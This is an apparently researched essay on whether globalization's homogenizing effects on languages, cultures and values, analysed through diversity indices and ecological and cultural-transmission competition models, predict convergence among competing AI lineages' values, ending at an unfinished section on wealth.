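# Cultural and Institutional Homogenization under Globalization, and What It Predicts about the Diversity of Competing AI Values

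## What the question is and how diversity is counted

Cultural homogenization is the loss of variety among human societies in their languages, customs, institutions or values. The term comes up mostly in arguments about globalization, the growth of trade, travel, migration and communication across borders. Critics fear a single commercial culture, which the political scientist Benjamin Barber named "McWorld". The economist Tyler Cowen replies in *The Fate of Culture* that the same trade has widened the choices open to almost everyone. Variety can shrink because groups grow more alike, which is called convergence, because a type dies out, or because a type survives while a rival gains nearly the whole population.

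A similar question arises about artificial intelligence. Several developers build AI systems, and these may have different value systems, meaning the goals, priorities and norms that guide what a person, group or AI system does. Each developer tends to produce an AI lineage, a line of systems descended from one another by retraining, copying or design. If lineages with different values compete for users, money and computing power, do their values stay different? AI lineages have not competed for long, so the closest evidence comes from human groups, which have competed and mixed for millennia.

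### Variety as insurance

The answer matters because some people are counting on a variety of values. Nobody knows for certain which values are right, so if many value systems shape the future, there is some chance that a good one is among them, whereas with only one, everything depends on that system. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to quantify this. In its example, one person in 10,000 would, after reflection, devote their resources to the correct values, equally many want the same resources for something incompatible, and everybody else is content with a good life close to home. Among ten powerful people, there is only about a 0.1% chance that even one would support the correct values. Among 100,000, about ten should, and they could buy up distant resources that most others hardly want. Past that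 point extra people add little, because the expected share of resources going to the correct values settles at p/(p + q), where p is the rate of people who support those values and q the rate of their rivals; here that is one half. More powerholders also mean more conflict and a greater chance that one of them wants to destroy things. Forethought's simple models put the best number at roughly 10,000 to a million powerholders. The essay warns that this range is very sensitive to guessed inputs and leaves out other reasons to spread power, and its overall best guess is that the ideal amount of moral diversity is greater than the models suggest.

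Those are numbers of people, and the calculation assumes that each differs from the next as much as two randomly chosen humans do. Forethought concedes that a small group which seized power together would be much more alike. AI lineages raise the same worry, with the further one that they might start out different and lose the difference. A dozen lineages that had drifted to the same values would still be a dozen lineages, and the insurance would be gone. (Some loss of variety would be welcome. Forethought counts it as a benefit of diversity that powerholders might argue one another into better values. Convergence because of good reasons is one thing, and convergence because the alternatives lost market share is another.)

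Stirling, in *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity*, makes the general case for diversifying when nobody can put sound probabilities on the outcomes, which is a fair description of moral uncertainty. But diversifying usually has drawbacks. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, notes that it means backing options that look worse today and giving up some standardization and economies of scale. In a competitive market, whoever keeps the worse-looking option alive bears these drawbacks, while everyone shares the benefit. This is at least an initial reason to doubt that competition will produce such diversity on its own.

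### What human cases can and cannot predict

Counting how many kinds of human variety were lost and how many survived is not a reliable way to estimate the odds that AI values will stay diverse. The result would depend entirely on which cases were counted. It would also assume that an AI lineage resembles a language, a church or a company in whatever respect decided the outcome, and that resemblance is in doubt.

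A better way to draw inferences about AI from human cases is to compare mechanisms. A language, for instance, becomes more useful as more people speak it, which gives parents a reason to raise children in the larger one. That mechanism applies to AI only if a value system also becomes more useful to its holder as more systems hold it. Perhaps some do (a norm about how to keep agreements might) and others don't. We therefore need to find what removed or preserved variety in each human case, and under what condition, before looking for that condition among AI systems. Ecologists' mathematical models of competition help state the conditions exactly.

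Predicting the diversity of AI values from human evidence can go wrong in two ways. The evidence may support the wrong mechanism, which is a real risk because countries are hard to compare. AI may also have mechanisms with no human counterpart, such as a developer's ability to copy a trained system exactly.

### Number, shares and distance

We need to define diversity before we can ask whether it is falling. Stirling finds that discussions of diversity in fields from ecology to energy policy rely on the same three properties. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the population is spread over them, and disparity is how different the types are from one another.

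Number alone can badly mislead. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, a mathematician's treatment of the subject, gives the case of the great apes: there are eight species, and 99.99% of the individuals belong to one of them, ours. Ecologists deal with this by computing an effective number of types. If pᵢ is the share of type i, the effective number is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where q sets how little the rare types count. At q = 0 the formula simply counts types. As q approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and for very large q it depends only on the share of the commonest type. A population split equally among S types scores S at every q, which gives the number a plain meaning.

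Four value systems with shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% have an effective number of 4 at q = 0, about 1.8 at q = 1 and about 1.2 as q approaches infinity. Three equally common systems have an effective number of 3 at every q, so the first set is more diverse at q = 0 and the second is more diverse at q = 1 or above. Leinster holds that no single q is correct, and different scientists choose different ones. For the insurance argument, the choice depends on how influence works. If a small minority can get what it cares about through trade, as in Forethought's model, rare value systems are valuable as insurance and a low q is appropriate. If the largest lineage decides everything, the three small systems are close to worthless as insurance and a high q is more appropriate.

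The measures so far ignore how different the types are from one another. In Stirling's example, twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) adjusts the effective number for this by giving every pair of types a similarity score, usually between 0 for nothing in common and 1 for identical. Three equally common value systems with nothing in common still have an effective number of 3, but if each pair has a similarity of 0.9, the number drops to about 1.07. Counting competing AI companies could therefore greatly overstate the diversity of their values if those values are similar. The weak point is the similarity score. Biologists can often base theirs on genetic distance, but for values somebody has to decide which disagreements matter,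 and Stirling acknowledges that such judgements depend on perspective.

### Between groups and within them

The other distinction is between how much groups differ from one another (between-group diversity) and how much the members of one group differ among themselves (within-group diversity). One can rise while the other falls.

Imagine two countries of equal size, each listening only to its own music. They begin to trade, and in the end people in both countries listen half to one music and half to the other. Alternatively, one music wins outright and both countries listen to nothing else. The effective numbers at q = 1 are these:

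| | Before trade | Half of each | One music wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each country | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Between the countries | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| World total | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In every column, the total is the within-country figure multiplied by the between-country figure, a relation that Leinster proves for this measure. The between-country figure is the effective number of distinct countries, so its minimum is 1. On a logarithmic scale, the parts add instead of multiplying, and the minimum is zero. Trade has therefore eliminated the difference between the countries, doubled the variety within each, and left the world total unchanged.

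The middle and right-hand columns have the same between-country figure, but both kinds of music survive in one column and only one kind survives in the other. A study that measures only whether countries are becoming more alike cannot distinguish these outcomes. Much of the disagreement over globalization comes from measuring different kinds of diversity. Cowen argues that the critics look at diversity across societies and ask whether Mexico City now resembles Cleveland, while he looks at what a person in either city can choose.

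Contact between cultures both adds to the stock of art and subtracts from it, but the arithmetic assumes that trade only redistributes a fixed stock of music. Cowen reports that the Inuit of Canada took up sculpture on a large scale only after an outsider introduced soapstone carving in 1948, and that the making of fine bark cloth in Tahiti declined as Western goods gained status. Cowen also concedes that some small cultures depend on having little internal diversity, so a wider range of choices removes what made them distinctive.

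In *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), a note on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, the statistician Cosma Shalizi was "half-convinced" by Cowen's book-length version of the argument. He objected that Cowen had never defined diversity, and that it was unclear whether variety across cultures and variety within one were comparable. Effective numbers partly answer this, because Reeve and colleagues require a given number to mean the same amount of diversity wherever it arises. This makes the two quantities comparable in size, but their relative value still depends on what the variety is for.

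Diversity within groups seems to insure against moral error less well than diversity between them. If every AI lineage adopted whatever values each user preferred, each would contain a great deal of variety, and the differences between lineages would vanish without any value system disappearing. But one developer could then remove a large part of that variety with a single retraining. Mixing does protect against the loss of a group. Leinster's measure of redundancy, which tracks how much variety would survive the loss of some groups, rises from 1 to 2 when the two countries mix, because either country could disappear and both kinds of music would survive. However, mixing does not protect against a pressure that acts on every group at once, and competition may well be such a pressure.

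Leinster also proves that splitting a group into two identical parts changes none of the three figures in the table. A developer that sells one system under two brand names therefore adds no diversity by these measures.

### Why the evidence is thinner than it looks

The world has nearly 200 countries, but they provide fewer independent cases than that because they copy each other and inherit from common ancestors. The statistician Francis Galton raised this difficulty in 1889, pointing out that if several tribes took a custom from one source, their versions are copies of one original and should not count as separate confirmations of a theory. Social scientists call this Galton's problem.

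Ignoring the links between nations can produce false correlations. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited articles, half on economic development and half on cultural values. Of the development articles, 42% included at least one attempt to correct for these links, compared with 8% of the values articles. The researchers then simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection, but neighbours tended to resemble each other on both. When that resemblance was strong, ordinary regression found a "significant" relationship up to 77% of the time, against the 5% expected by chance. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations with controls for the links between nations, and six became compatible with no association. They tested only simple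 versions of the published claims, so this does not refute the six papers.

Earlier studies had reported that societies with more infectious disease were more authoritarian, less democratic and richer in languages. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) found that across 50 states these associations were weak or absent after accounting for shared ancestry and proximity. The paper notes that skipping this correction means assuming the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe.

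Correcting for links between countries by default doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) uses simulations to show that a standard correction may remove a bias, introduce a new one, make an estimate more or less precise, or do nothing, depending on what links the countries. It recommends modeling the actual process. This matters especially here, because copying is one of the processes that make societies alike. Jahn argued in *Globalization as ‘Galton's Problem’* (2006) that globalization is itself a form of diffusion, so a study that filters out copying to isolate the effect of globalization may remove much of what it set out to measure. Braun and Gilardi (2006) describe a wider shift in political science from treating the interdependence of countries as a nuisance to studying how policies spread.

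The remaining difficulty is that there has been only one modern globalization, and no statistical method can correct for that. Cowen points to earlier episodes, among them the surge of trade and migration between 1800 and the First World War and the long contraction after the fall of Rome. These episodes are few, they differ in almost everything else as well as in the volume of contact, and the later ones grew out of the earlier ones. Languages, company law, films and religions are not independent cases either, because the same empires, and later the same dominant economy, influenced all of them. Direct evidence of a mechanism, such as a parent choosing a language for a child or a firm choosing where to incorporate, therefore deserves more weight than a correlation across countries.

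## When competition leaves one winner and when it leaves several

People often expect competition to end with a single winner. Ecologists have a strict version of this idea, the competitive exclusion principle: two types living on exactly the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s the biologist Georgii Gause grew protozoa together and found that species with similar needs could not go on sharing a habitat. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, made the idea famous and, as Simha and colleagues (2022) recount, defended it partly by analogy with individuals competing in an open market. (The anthropologist Robert Carneiro later applied the principle to states.)

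Competitors nevertheless often coexist in nature. Many species of plankton, for example, live in the same water and need the same scarce nutrients. Simha and colleagues observe that anyone who accepts the principle has to find an ecological difference to explain every such case. Since no two species are exactly alike, people who look for a difference will nearly always find one, so the principle predicts very little unless we also know how much difference allows species to coexist.

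Solé, Corominas-Murtra and Fortuny (2010), in *Diversity, competition, extinction*, review models of language change that borrow from ecology, and they use the standard equations for two competitors:

dx/dt = μ₁x(1 − x − β₁₂y)

dy/dt = μ₂y(1 − y − β₂₁x)

Here x and y are the sizes of the two populations, each as a fraction of the number the habitat could support if that population lived there alone, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their growth rates. β₁₂ is the harm that a member of the second population does to the first, relative to the harm that the first population's members do to one another.

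Suppose that the second population has filled the habitat (y = 1) and a few members of the first arrive. With x close to zero, the newcomers grow at a rate of μ₁(1 − β₁₂) per head. They increase if β₁₂ is below 1, which means that a resident slows their growth less than another member of their own population would. If each population can grow from rarity like this, both persist. If only one can, it takes over. If neither can, whichever is well established keeps the other out, so the outcome depends on history. The populations compete in all three cases, so we can't tell how many will remain just from knowing that they compete. It helps far more to know whether each one grows or shrinks when it is rare.

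In the special case where competitors are perfectly equal, the equations leave any mixture of them unchanged. Real populations are finite, though, so random changes can eliminate a competitor. Stauffer and Schulze, in *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages*, give the example of a population that gains or loses one member at random at each step. On average its size never changes, but it eventually reaches zero and stays there. Equal strength therefore doesn't protect variety forever, although in a large population variety may take a very long time to disappear.

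A type can escape exclusion if it has a niche, a set of conditions or users in which it does better than its rivals. Its members then compete mainly with each other, which a β below 1 represents. A type can also escape if being rare gives it an advantage, as when a predator hunts the most common prey and overlooks the rest. Ecologists call this negative frequency dependence. Separation also helps preserve variety, because different types may win in different places even if only one survives in each. Positive frequency dependence, where a type becomes more attractive or successful as it becomes more common, works against variety.

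### Languages and the pull of numbers

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, built a very simple model of how two languages compete when the larger one attracts more people. Everybody speaks one of two languages, X or Y, and anybody may meet anybody. Let x be the share of people who speak X. Each speaker of Y switches to X at a rate that rises with x and with the status of X, a number s between 0 and 1 that stands for the social and economic opportunities that the language offers. The status of Y is 1 − s. If the switching rate is x^a·s in one direction and (1 − x)^a·(1 − s) in the other, then arrivals minus departures give

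dx/dt = (1 − x)x^a·s − x(1 − x)^a·(1 − s)

The exponent a measures how strongly a language's share of speakers affects the rate at which others adopt it. When that share doubles, the rate at which each non-speaker adopts the language rises about 2.5-fold if a = 1.31 and about 1.7-fold if a = 0.8.

Taking out the common factor x(1 − x) shows where change stops:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[s·x^(a−1) − (1 − s)(1 − x)^(a−1)]

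The share stays put at x = 0, at x = 1, and wherever the bracket is zero. Unless a is exactly 1, that happens at

x* = 1 / (1 + (s/(1 − s))^(1/(a−1)))

When a is above 1, the bracket increases with x. It is negative below x* and positive above it, so any departure from x* grows until everyone speaks the same language. When a is below 1, the bracket decreases with x. It is positive below x* and negative above it, so the shares return to x*. When a = 1, the bracket is the constant 2s − 1, and the language with the higher status ends up with all the speakers from any starting share.

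For a language with a status of 0.6, x* is about 21% when a = 1.31. The language eventually gains every speaker if it starts above that share and dies out if it starts below, despite its higher status. With a status of 0.7, it would need to start with only about 6% to win. When the status is 0.6 and a = 0.8, x* is about 88%, and the population settles at 88% and 12% as long as both languages start with some speakers.

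At a = 0.8, a language still attracts each outsider more strongly the more speakers it has. The smaller language survives because this attraction grows less than proportionally with the number of speakers, so a language with very few speakers gains more people per speaker than it loses. A benefit from being common therefore produces a single winner only if it rises at least in proportion to the number of holders.

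Abrams and Strogatz concluded that two languages cannot coexist stably. That conclusion requires the model's parameter *a* to be above 1, and Seoane and Mira (2017), in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages*, point out that both languages can survive when it is below 1. Abrams and Strogatz fitted their model to data from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, and found a mean *a* of 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.25. They had not expected the values to be so similar across cultures. Otero-Espinar, Seoane and colleagues report in *Analytic solution of a model of language competition* that no study with real data has found the values this model needs for coexistence.

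This is weaker support for the one-winner outcome than it looks. Each curve has four adjustable numbers (the exponent, the status, the speed of change and the starting share), and some of the data were makeshift. For Quechua in Peru, Abrams and Strogatz estimated the language's history from the share of Catholic masses that priests offered in it. The larger problem is that they chose endangered languages, so their sample can show how a decline unfolds but not how often two languages in contact coexist stably. Researchers have since applied the same equation to religious affiliation, and the same caution applies there.

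The model also treats status as fixed. Abrams and Strogatz mention Quebec, where laws, schooling and advertising slowed the decline of French by raising its status. When they let a language's status rise as the language declined, a bilingual society became stable. In effect, such a policy gives the rarer language an advantage that competition between the languages did not provide.

New variants can keep one language from dominating as well. Solé and colleagues describe a model by the physicist Damián Zanette in which no language has higher status, people leave rare languages for common ones, and speakers also alter their language at random. With very many possible languages, the share x of the leading one changes as

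dx/dt = ρx²(1 − x) − μx

where ρ is the strength of recruitment and μ the rate of alteration. A dominant language can last only if μ is less than a quarter of ρ. At a tenth of ρ, for instance, a language that starts above about 11% climbs to about 89%, while one that starts lower breaks up. Past the threshold, no language stays dominant at all, however large it was. Whether numbers attract people is thus only half of the matter, and the other half is how quickly those people diverge once they have joined.

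### People who speak both

The original equation leaves out people who speak two languages. Mira and Paredes (2005), in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, added a bilingual group. A speaker of X who takes up Y also keeps X with probability k, which they interpret as the similarity of the two languages. k is 0 if speakers of one language cannot converse with speakers of the other, and 1 if the languages are the same. Bilinguals count toward the attraction of both languages. The bilingual group loses a language mainly when its speakers die.

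Their test case was Galicia, in northwest Spain, where most people spoke both Galician and Castilian Spanish. Using figures from before 1978, when political support began to raise the status of Galician, they estimated a = 1.5, a status of 0.26 for Galician and a similarity of 0.80. In their simulations, the low-status language survived if similarity was above a certain threshold and died out otherwise.

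Otero-Espinar and colleagues then analyzed the model mathematically and found that bilingualism makes coexistence possible but doesn't guarantee it. If a is above 1, a population in which everybody speaks only X, or only Y, is stable no matter how similar the languages are. Greater similarity and more equal status can make a mixed population stable too, but whether the population reaches that state depends on the starting shares of speakers. The earlier simulations had missed the small ranges of starting shares from which one language still takes over.

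The result also depends on how people regard bilinguals. Seoane and Mira compare the model with one by James Minett and William Wang, in which only monolingual speakers attract converts and one language always dies. Later work that they review finds that bilingualism lasts only if people treat bilinguals as representatives of the other language, and if they leave the bilingual group less often than they join it, presumably because speaking both languages is useful in itself. For Galicia, a newer fit gives the two languages nearly equal status (0.46 and 0.54) and a similarity of 0.71, which is compatible with lasting coexistence. But the same data also fit a wide range of final shares, so the forecast is weak.

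Similarity has opposite effects in models of ecological and language competition. Similar species use the same resources and are more likely to exclude each other, whereas similar languages are easier to maintain side by side. This is a drawback for anyone who values variety, because the languages most likely to survive together are those that differ least.

### Distance, borders and Axelrod's model

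These results all assume that everybody mixes with everybody. When people mostly meet their neighbours, a language's attraction depends on how many people nearby speak it. Solé and colleagues simulate two languages that start in different halves of a territory, with a = 1.3 and a slightly higher status for one language. Each language wins in its own half, so both survive. To use the distinction from the earlier example about trade in music, exclusion has removed variety within each place but not between places.

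Seoane and Mira review simulations by Marco Patriarca and Els Heinsalu in which speakers wander across a plane. A language with a status of 0.45 drove out one with a status of 0.55 when its speakers started close together, but disappeared when they started spread out. Both languages survived only where barriers such as mountains or water limited mixing. Solé and colleagues add that globalization has weakened the protection such barriers provide.

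In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a model in which difference can persist even between people who live side by side. It has no status and no advantage from numbers. Each person on a grid has a culture, which is a list of features (say, language, religion and style of dress), and each feature takes one of several possible traits. The simulation repeats one rule:

1. Pick a person and one of that person's neighbours at random.
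2. Let them interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree.
3. If they interact, change one feature on which they differ so that they now agree on it.

In Axelrod's model, two neighbours who agree on two features out of five interact with a probability of 40%. If they do, they will agree on three, and their chance of interacting next time rises to 60%. Every interaction makes the pair more alike, but the whole grid doesn't always become uniform, because neighbours who agree on nothing never interact. A border between two groups becomes permanent once the people on either side have nothing in common. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* sketches a proof that the process always ends in a frozen state, in which each pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. The starting cultures and chance determine which frozen state it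 reaches.

Local agreement can therefore produce lasting global difference, but only if there was enough difference at the start. With five features and two possible traits for each, two random people disagree on everything about 3% of the time. With ten possible traits, they do so 59% of the time. In Axelrod's simulations, more cultures survived when each feature had more possible traits. Fewer survived when there were more features, since each extra feature is another chance to have something in common, and when people interacted over longer distances. Surprisingly, very large territories ended up with fewer cultures than medium-sized ones.

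Adding long-distance links to the grid makes uniformity more likely. On a network with a few extremely well-connected hubs, the number of traits needed to keep cultures apart rises with the population, so a large enough network of this kind always becomes uniform. A single broadcast message makes the population more uniform if it is weak, but can fragment it if it is strong, because the people who align with the message lose whatever they had in common with those who do not.

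The frozen borders are also vulnerable to cultural drift, which is change that selection does not direct. If people occasionally change a trait at random, two people with no traits in common will sometimes come to share one by chance. They can then interact, and one culture may absorb the other. A low rate of random change therefore turns a patchwork of cultures into a single one, while a high rate creates new differences as fast as interaction removes them. The threshold between these outcomes falls as the population grows, so in a very large population even rare changes can maintain variety.

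*Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011) reports that diversity is much more robust when people respond to the groups around them instead of to one neighbour at a time. A lone eccentric who happens to share a trait with outsiders then has little effect, because the rest of the eccentric's group outweighs that one person. The paper concludes that cultural groups may sustain global diversity by discouraging experimentation among their members.

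Something similar happens with opinions that vary by degree. Suppose each opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and two people compromise only if their opinions lie within some tolerance of each other. A tolerance above one half leads everyone to the same opinion. A smaller one leaves separate clusters, and their number is roughly one divided by twice the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.1 leaves about five. Variety again survives because people refuse to engage with those who are too different.

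None of this is a measurement of real cultures. Seoane and Mira treat Axelrod's model as an idealized limit in which isolated cultures survive and cultures in intense contact merge. They argue that when people still differ after long, close contact, the cause must be something the model leaves out.

### Minorities that work harder

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier proposed one candidate, which is parents. In the model of Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, society has two traits, which might be religions or attitudes to risk. A parent with trait i passes it on directly with probability dᵢ. If that fails, the child copies a random adult, who has trait i with probability qᵢ, the trait's share of the population. The share then changes as

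dqᵢ/dt = qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)(dᵢ − dⱼ)

If dᵢ and dⱼ are fixed, the trait with the higher one takes over, exactly as in the language model at a = 1. Bisin and Verdier, however, let parents choose how hard to try. Parents in the model judge their children's lives by their own preferences, a bias that the economists call imperfect empathy, so each wants a child with the same trait. Let ΔVᵢ be how much a parent with trait i minds having a child with the other one. Direct teaching only matters if the child would otherwise pick up the other trait, which happens with probability 1 − qᵢ. When the cost of teaching rises with the square of the effort, the best choice is

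dᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)ΔVᵢ

Parents in a large majority can put less effort into passing on their trait, because their children will probably pick it up from society anyway. This difference in deliberate effort produces negative frequency dependence, meaning that a group has an advantage when it is rare. Suppose that ΔV, which measures how much parents care about passing on their trait, is 0.6 for group A and 0.2 for group B. When B makes up 5% of the population, its parents succeed directly with a probability of 19%, against 3% for A's parents, so B grows even though its parents care much less. The efforts are equal when A's share is ΔV_A/(ΔV_A + ΔV_B), here 75%, and the population returns to that mixture from any starting point at which both groups exist.

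Similar reasoning applies to marriage. In *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), Bisin and Verdier show with a model that members of minority groups search harder for spouses from their own group, which helps them pass on ethnic and religious traits. Where parents can choose neighbours and schools, they can also use those choices to compensate for being outnumbered.

The teaching is wasteful in that the two groups' efforts cancel out at the resting point, and both could stop without changing the shares. But a group that stopped alone would shrink. Variety survives in this model because both groups keep teaching.

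The result depends on how children learn. Bisin and Verdier also consider a child who adopts the parent's trait directly only if the first outside role model happens to share it. Teaching then works poorly for a small minority, whose children seldom meet such a person. With the same values of ΔV as before, the 75/25 mixture disappears, and A takes over if it starts above 25% and dies out if it starts below. One trait also wins if parents can respond only by having more children, not by teaching them more intensively, because majority parents can expect more of their children to turn out like them and so have larger families.

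When groups differ in fertility for external reasons but parents still choose how much effort to put into teaching their values, the slower-growing group keeps a smaller share and doesn't vanish. This result assumes that parents in a near-total majority make almost no effort, but it only requires that they make less effort than parents in a tiny minority. Even that might not hold if the majority runs the schools and keeps promoting its values.

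Blending can also remove variety, even if no group dies out or loses members to a rival. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, discuss traits that vary by degree, such as patience. If a child's trait is a weighted average of the parent's trait and the average in society, every family drifts towards the same value. A minority's efforts to pass on its trait preserve variety most readily when children adopt one trait or the other whole.

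Some kinds of variety also benefit more than others. The same survey describes a model by Jiabin Wu and Hanzhe Zhang with left, centre and right ideologies. If people at each extreme dislike the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they dislike the centre, the centre disappears and only the two extremes survive, because centrist parents have less reason to teach their views intensively.

Parents' incentives may also depend on how common their trait is. In *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission* (2026), Bisin and Verdier show that minorities are safest when parents value passing on a trait more the rarer it is. If they value it less when it is rare, because a minority child faces a poorer life, the outcome depends on whether this effect outweighs the advantage of rarity. If the value of passing on the trait, ΔVᵢ, rises in direct proportion to the trait's share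 of the population, the two effects cancel out exactly, and the trait of the group with the stronger attachment spreads to everyone.

This protection also depends on parents knowing that they are in a minority. *Cultural Transmission with Incomplete Information* (Della Lena and Panebianco, 2019) drops the assumption that parents know their group's size. Parents still put in less effort when they believe their group is larger, but their effort can rise with the group's actual share, in which case the protection is lost. *Economics of cultural change*, a 2025 model, lets parents decide how open their children should be to other groups. It has three possible long-run results: a single trait, coexistence with contact, or segregation without contact.

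### Conditions and predicted outcomes

More than one of the conditions below can hold at once, and their relative strength then matters. For example, a language may attract speakers because many people already use it, and also have a government that supports it when it declines.

| Condition | What happens to a rare type | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Types use the same resource in the same way, and success per head does not depend on share | It grows only if it is the better competitor | The better competitor takes everything, whatever the starting shares |
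| Each type has its own niche | It grows | Several types persist |
| The pull of numbers rises more than in proportion to share (a above 1) | It shrinks | One winner, which starting shares and status decide |
| The pull of numbers rises less than in proportion to share (a below 1) | It grows | Several types persist in unequal shares |
| Holders of a rare type work harder to pass it on, and their effort is effective | It grows | Several types persist, at a continuing cost |
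| Contact is mostly local | It can survive where it is locally common | One winner in each place, with variety between places |
| People can hold two similar types at once | It may survive if status is fairly equal | Coexistence is possible but depends on starting shares |
| People influence only those who already resemble them | It survives if its neighbours share nothing with it | Differences freeze, though wider contact or occasional random change can dissolve them |
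| Each generation averages the traits around it | It blends into the rest | Convergence without a winner |
| New variants arise quickly compared with recruitment to the leading type | New rare types keep replacing old ones | No type stays dominant |

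## Language loss

Languages are the strongest case of homogenization, and also one of the clearest examples of something that becomes more useful as more people share it. The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, a standard catalogue, lists 7,170 living languages. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* divides a nearly identical total into 3,193 endangered languages (44%), 3,479 stable ones, and 487 used by governments, schools and the media.

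According to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), "living" languages include those that nobody speaks as a first language any more, if a community still identifies with them. The share counted as endangered also depends on the definition, with estimates ranging from 25% to a majority. The University of Amsterdam's *More than half of now living languages endangered* (2018) reports the higher figure, from a study that merged three databases.

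Speakers are spread very unevenly across languages. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* reports that 23 languages account for more than half of the world's population, while endangered languages often have fewer than 1,000 users. The first figure alone caps the effective number of languages at about 810 for q = 1, and the true number must be lower because speakers are also unevenly spread among the 23 languages and among the rest. If 1,500 languages with 1,000 speakers each disappeared, the plain count would fall by a fifth, but the figure at q = 1, like any measure that weights languages by their share of speakers, would hardly change, because those languages together have only about 0.02% of the world's population.

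### One every two weeks, or one every three months

The most quoted rate of loss is one language every two weeks, which Kamal (2022), in *Alarm*, repeated for International Mother Language Day. The figure is a projection, not a count of recorded language deaths. In *Why worry if languages die?*, the linguist David Crystal explains the calculation: half of about 6,000 languages may die out this century, and 3,000 in 100 years is roughly one every two weeks. With 7,000 languages, the same calculation gives one every ten days. The Rosetta Project's *New Estimates on the Rate of Global Language Loss* suggests that the claim grew out of estimates by another linguist, Michael Krauss, who never made it himself.

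*New Knowledge* (2013), by Campbell, Heaton and colleagues, reports that their Catalogue of Endangered Languages contains 639 languages known to be extinct. Of these, 227 died out after 1960, or 4.3 a year, though the abstract gives 3.5. The count is a minimum because it misses any language that vanished before a linguist heard of it.

Both rates could be about right because they cover different periods. The count covers recent decades, while Crystal's figure is an average over a century that is mostly still to come. Campbell and colleagues list 407 languages that probably have fewer than ten speakers left, so the rate is likely to rise even if no other language declines.

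The usual totals of language loss leave out new languages. In *A cost-and-benefit approach to language loss*, the linguist Salikoko Mufwene (2016) argues for counting both gains and losses. Latin displaced Celtic languages across southwestern Europe and then broke up into the Romance languages, and English has been developing distinct varieties in Africa and Asia. But Mufwene thinks that English and Spanish have displaced more languages in the settler colonies than they have produced there. The new languages are also closely related to one another, so they do little to restore the disparity lost when whole language families disappear. Campbell and colleagues report that 100 of the world's roughly 420 language families have no surviving languages, and that 28 of those families disappeared after 1960.

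### Roads, schools and neighbours

*Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest statistical study of the causes of language loss. It covers 6,511 spoken languages and 51 possible predictors, including the number of speakers, neighbouring languages, terrain, roads, schooling, income, climate and legal recognition.

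Their measure of endangerment has seven levels and relies heavily on whether each generation still passes the language to the next. A "threatened" language is losing first-language speakers, an "endangered" one has only adult speakers, a "critically endangered" one has only elderly speakers, and a "sleeping" one has no first-language speakers. Of the languages studied, 37% were threatened or worse, and 13% of those were already sleeping.

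To address Galton's problem, the study's model allows each language's status to depend on that of nearby languages, languages it is in contact with and its relatives, and then measures how much the predictors add. The researchers selected predictors using two thirds of the languages and tested them on the remaining third. Their best model explains 34% of the variation, about as much as similar models explain for endangered species. The rest comes from local history and from causes that nobody has measured worldwide.

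Five factors predicted language endangerment worldwide. The strongest was the number of first-language speakers, although small languages are not necessarily endangered. Some languages of Papua New Guinea have only a few hundred speakers and are stable. Domari, an Indo-European language with over a quarter of a million speakers, is endangered because its speakers are not reliably passing it on. A language was also at greater risk if many of the languages around it were endangered, which suggests that some pressures act on whole regions.

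More surprisingly, languages that border or overlap with many others were less endangered on average. Languages on islands or in steep or rugged country were no safer than the rest. These results are hard to reconcile with the simulations in which a smaller language survived only behind mountains or water. Bromham and colleagues conclude that regular contact with speakers of another language does not usually endanger a language by itself, since people in such places often learn their neighbours' languages and keep their own.

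Roads predict language endangerment. Wealth, urban growth and building did not predict it consistently, so the association is not a by-product of them. Bromham and colleagues think roads matter because they connect remote communities to larger towns, and so to commerce and central government, with villagers leaving for work and outsiders moving in. This is a reasonable guess, but the study has no data on who used the roads or what languages they spoke when they arrived.

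The last of the five is schooling. Languages are more endangered in countries where people spend more years at school, and schooling predicts endangerment much better than income does. The figures are national averages, so they are weak evidence about a minority within a country, but a study of a remote Indigenous community in northern Australia found the same pattern among individuals. Laws that provide for teaching in minority languages had no measurable protective effect worldwide. One reason may be that such laws differ in purpose. Under the United States' Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for example, schools used children's first languages mainly to help them move to English.

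The researchers projected future losses mostly from the ages of speakers. If only adults speak a language now, it will have no first-language speakers once those adults die, unless somebody intervenes. Applying this to every language whose transmission to children has already weakened, they predict that the rate of loss will at least triple within 40 years and that at least 1,500 languages will no longer be spoken by 2100. That averages about one every 19 days, much closer to Crystal's figure than to the historical count. The projection is cautious in assuming that languages that are stable today will stay so, but it also assumes that no revival succeeds.

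### Is wealth to blame?

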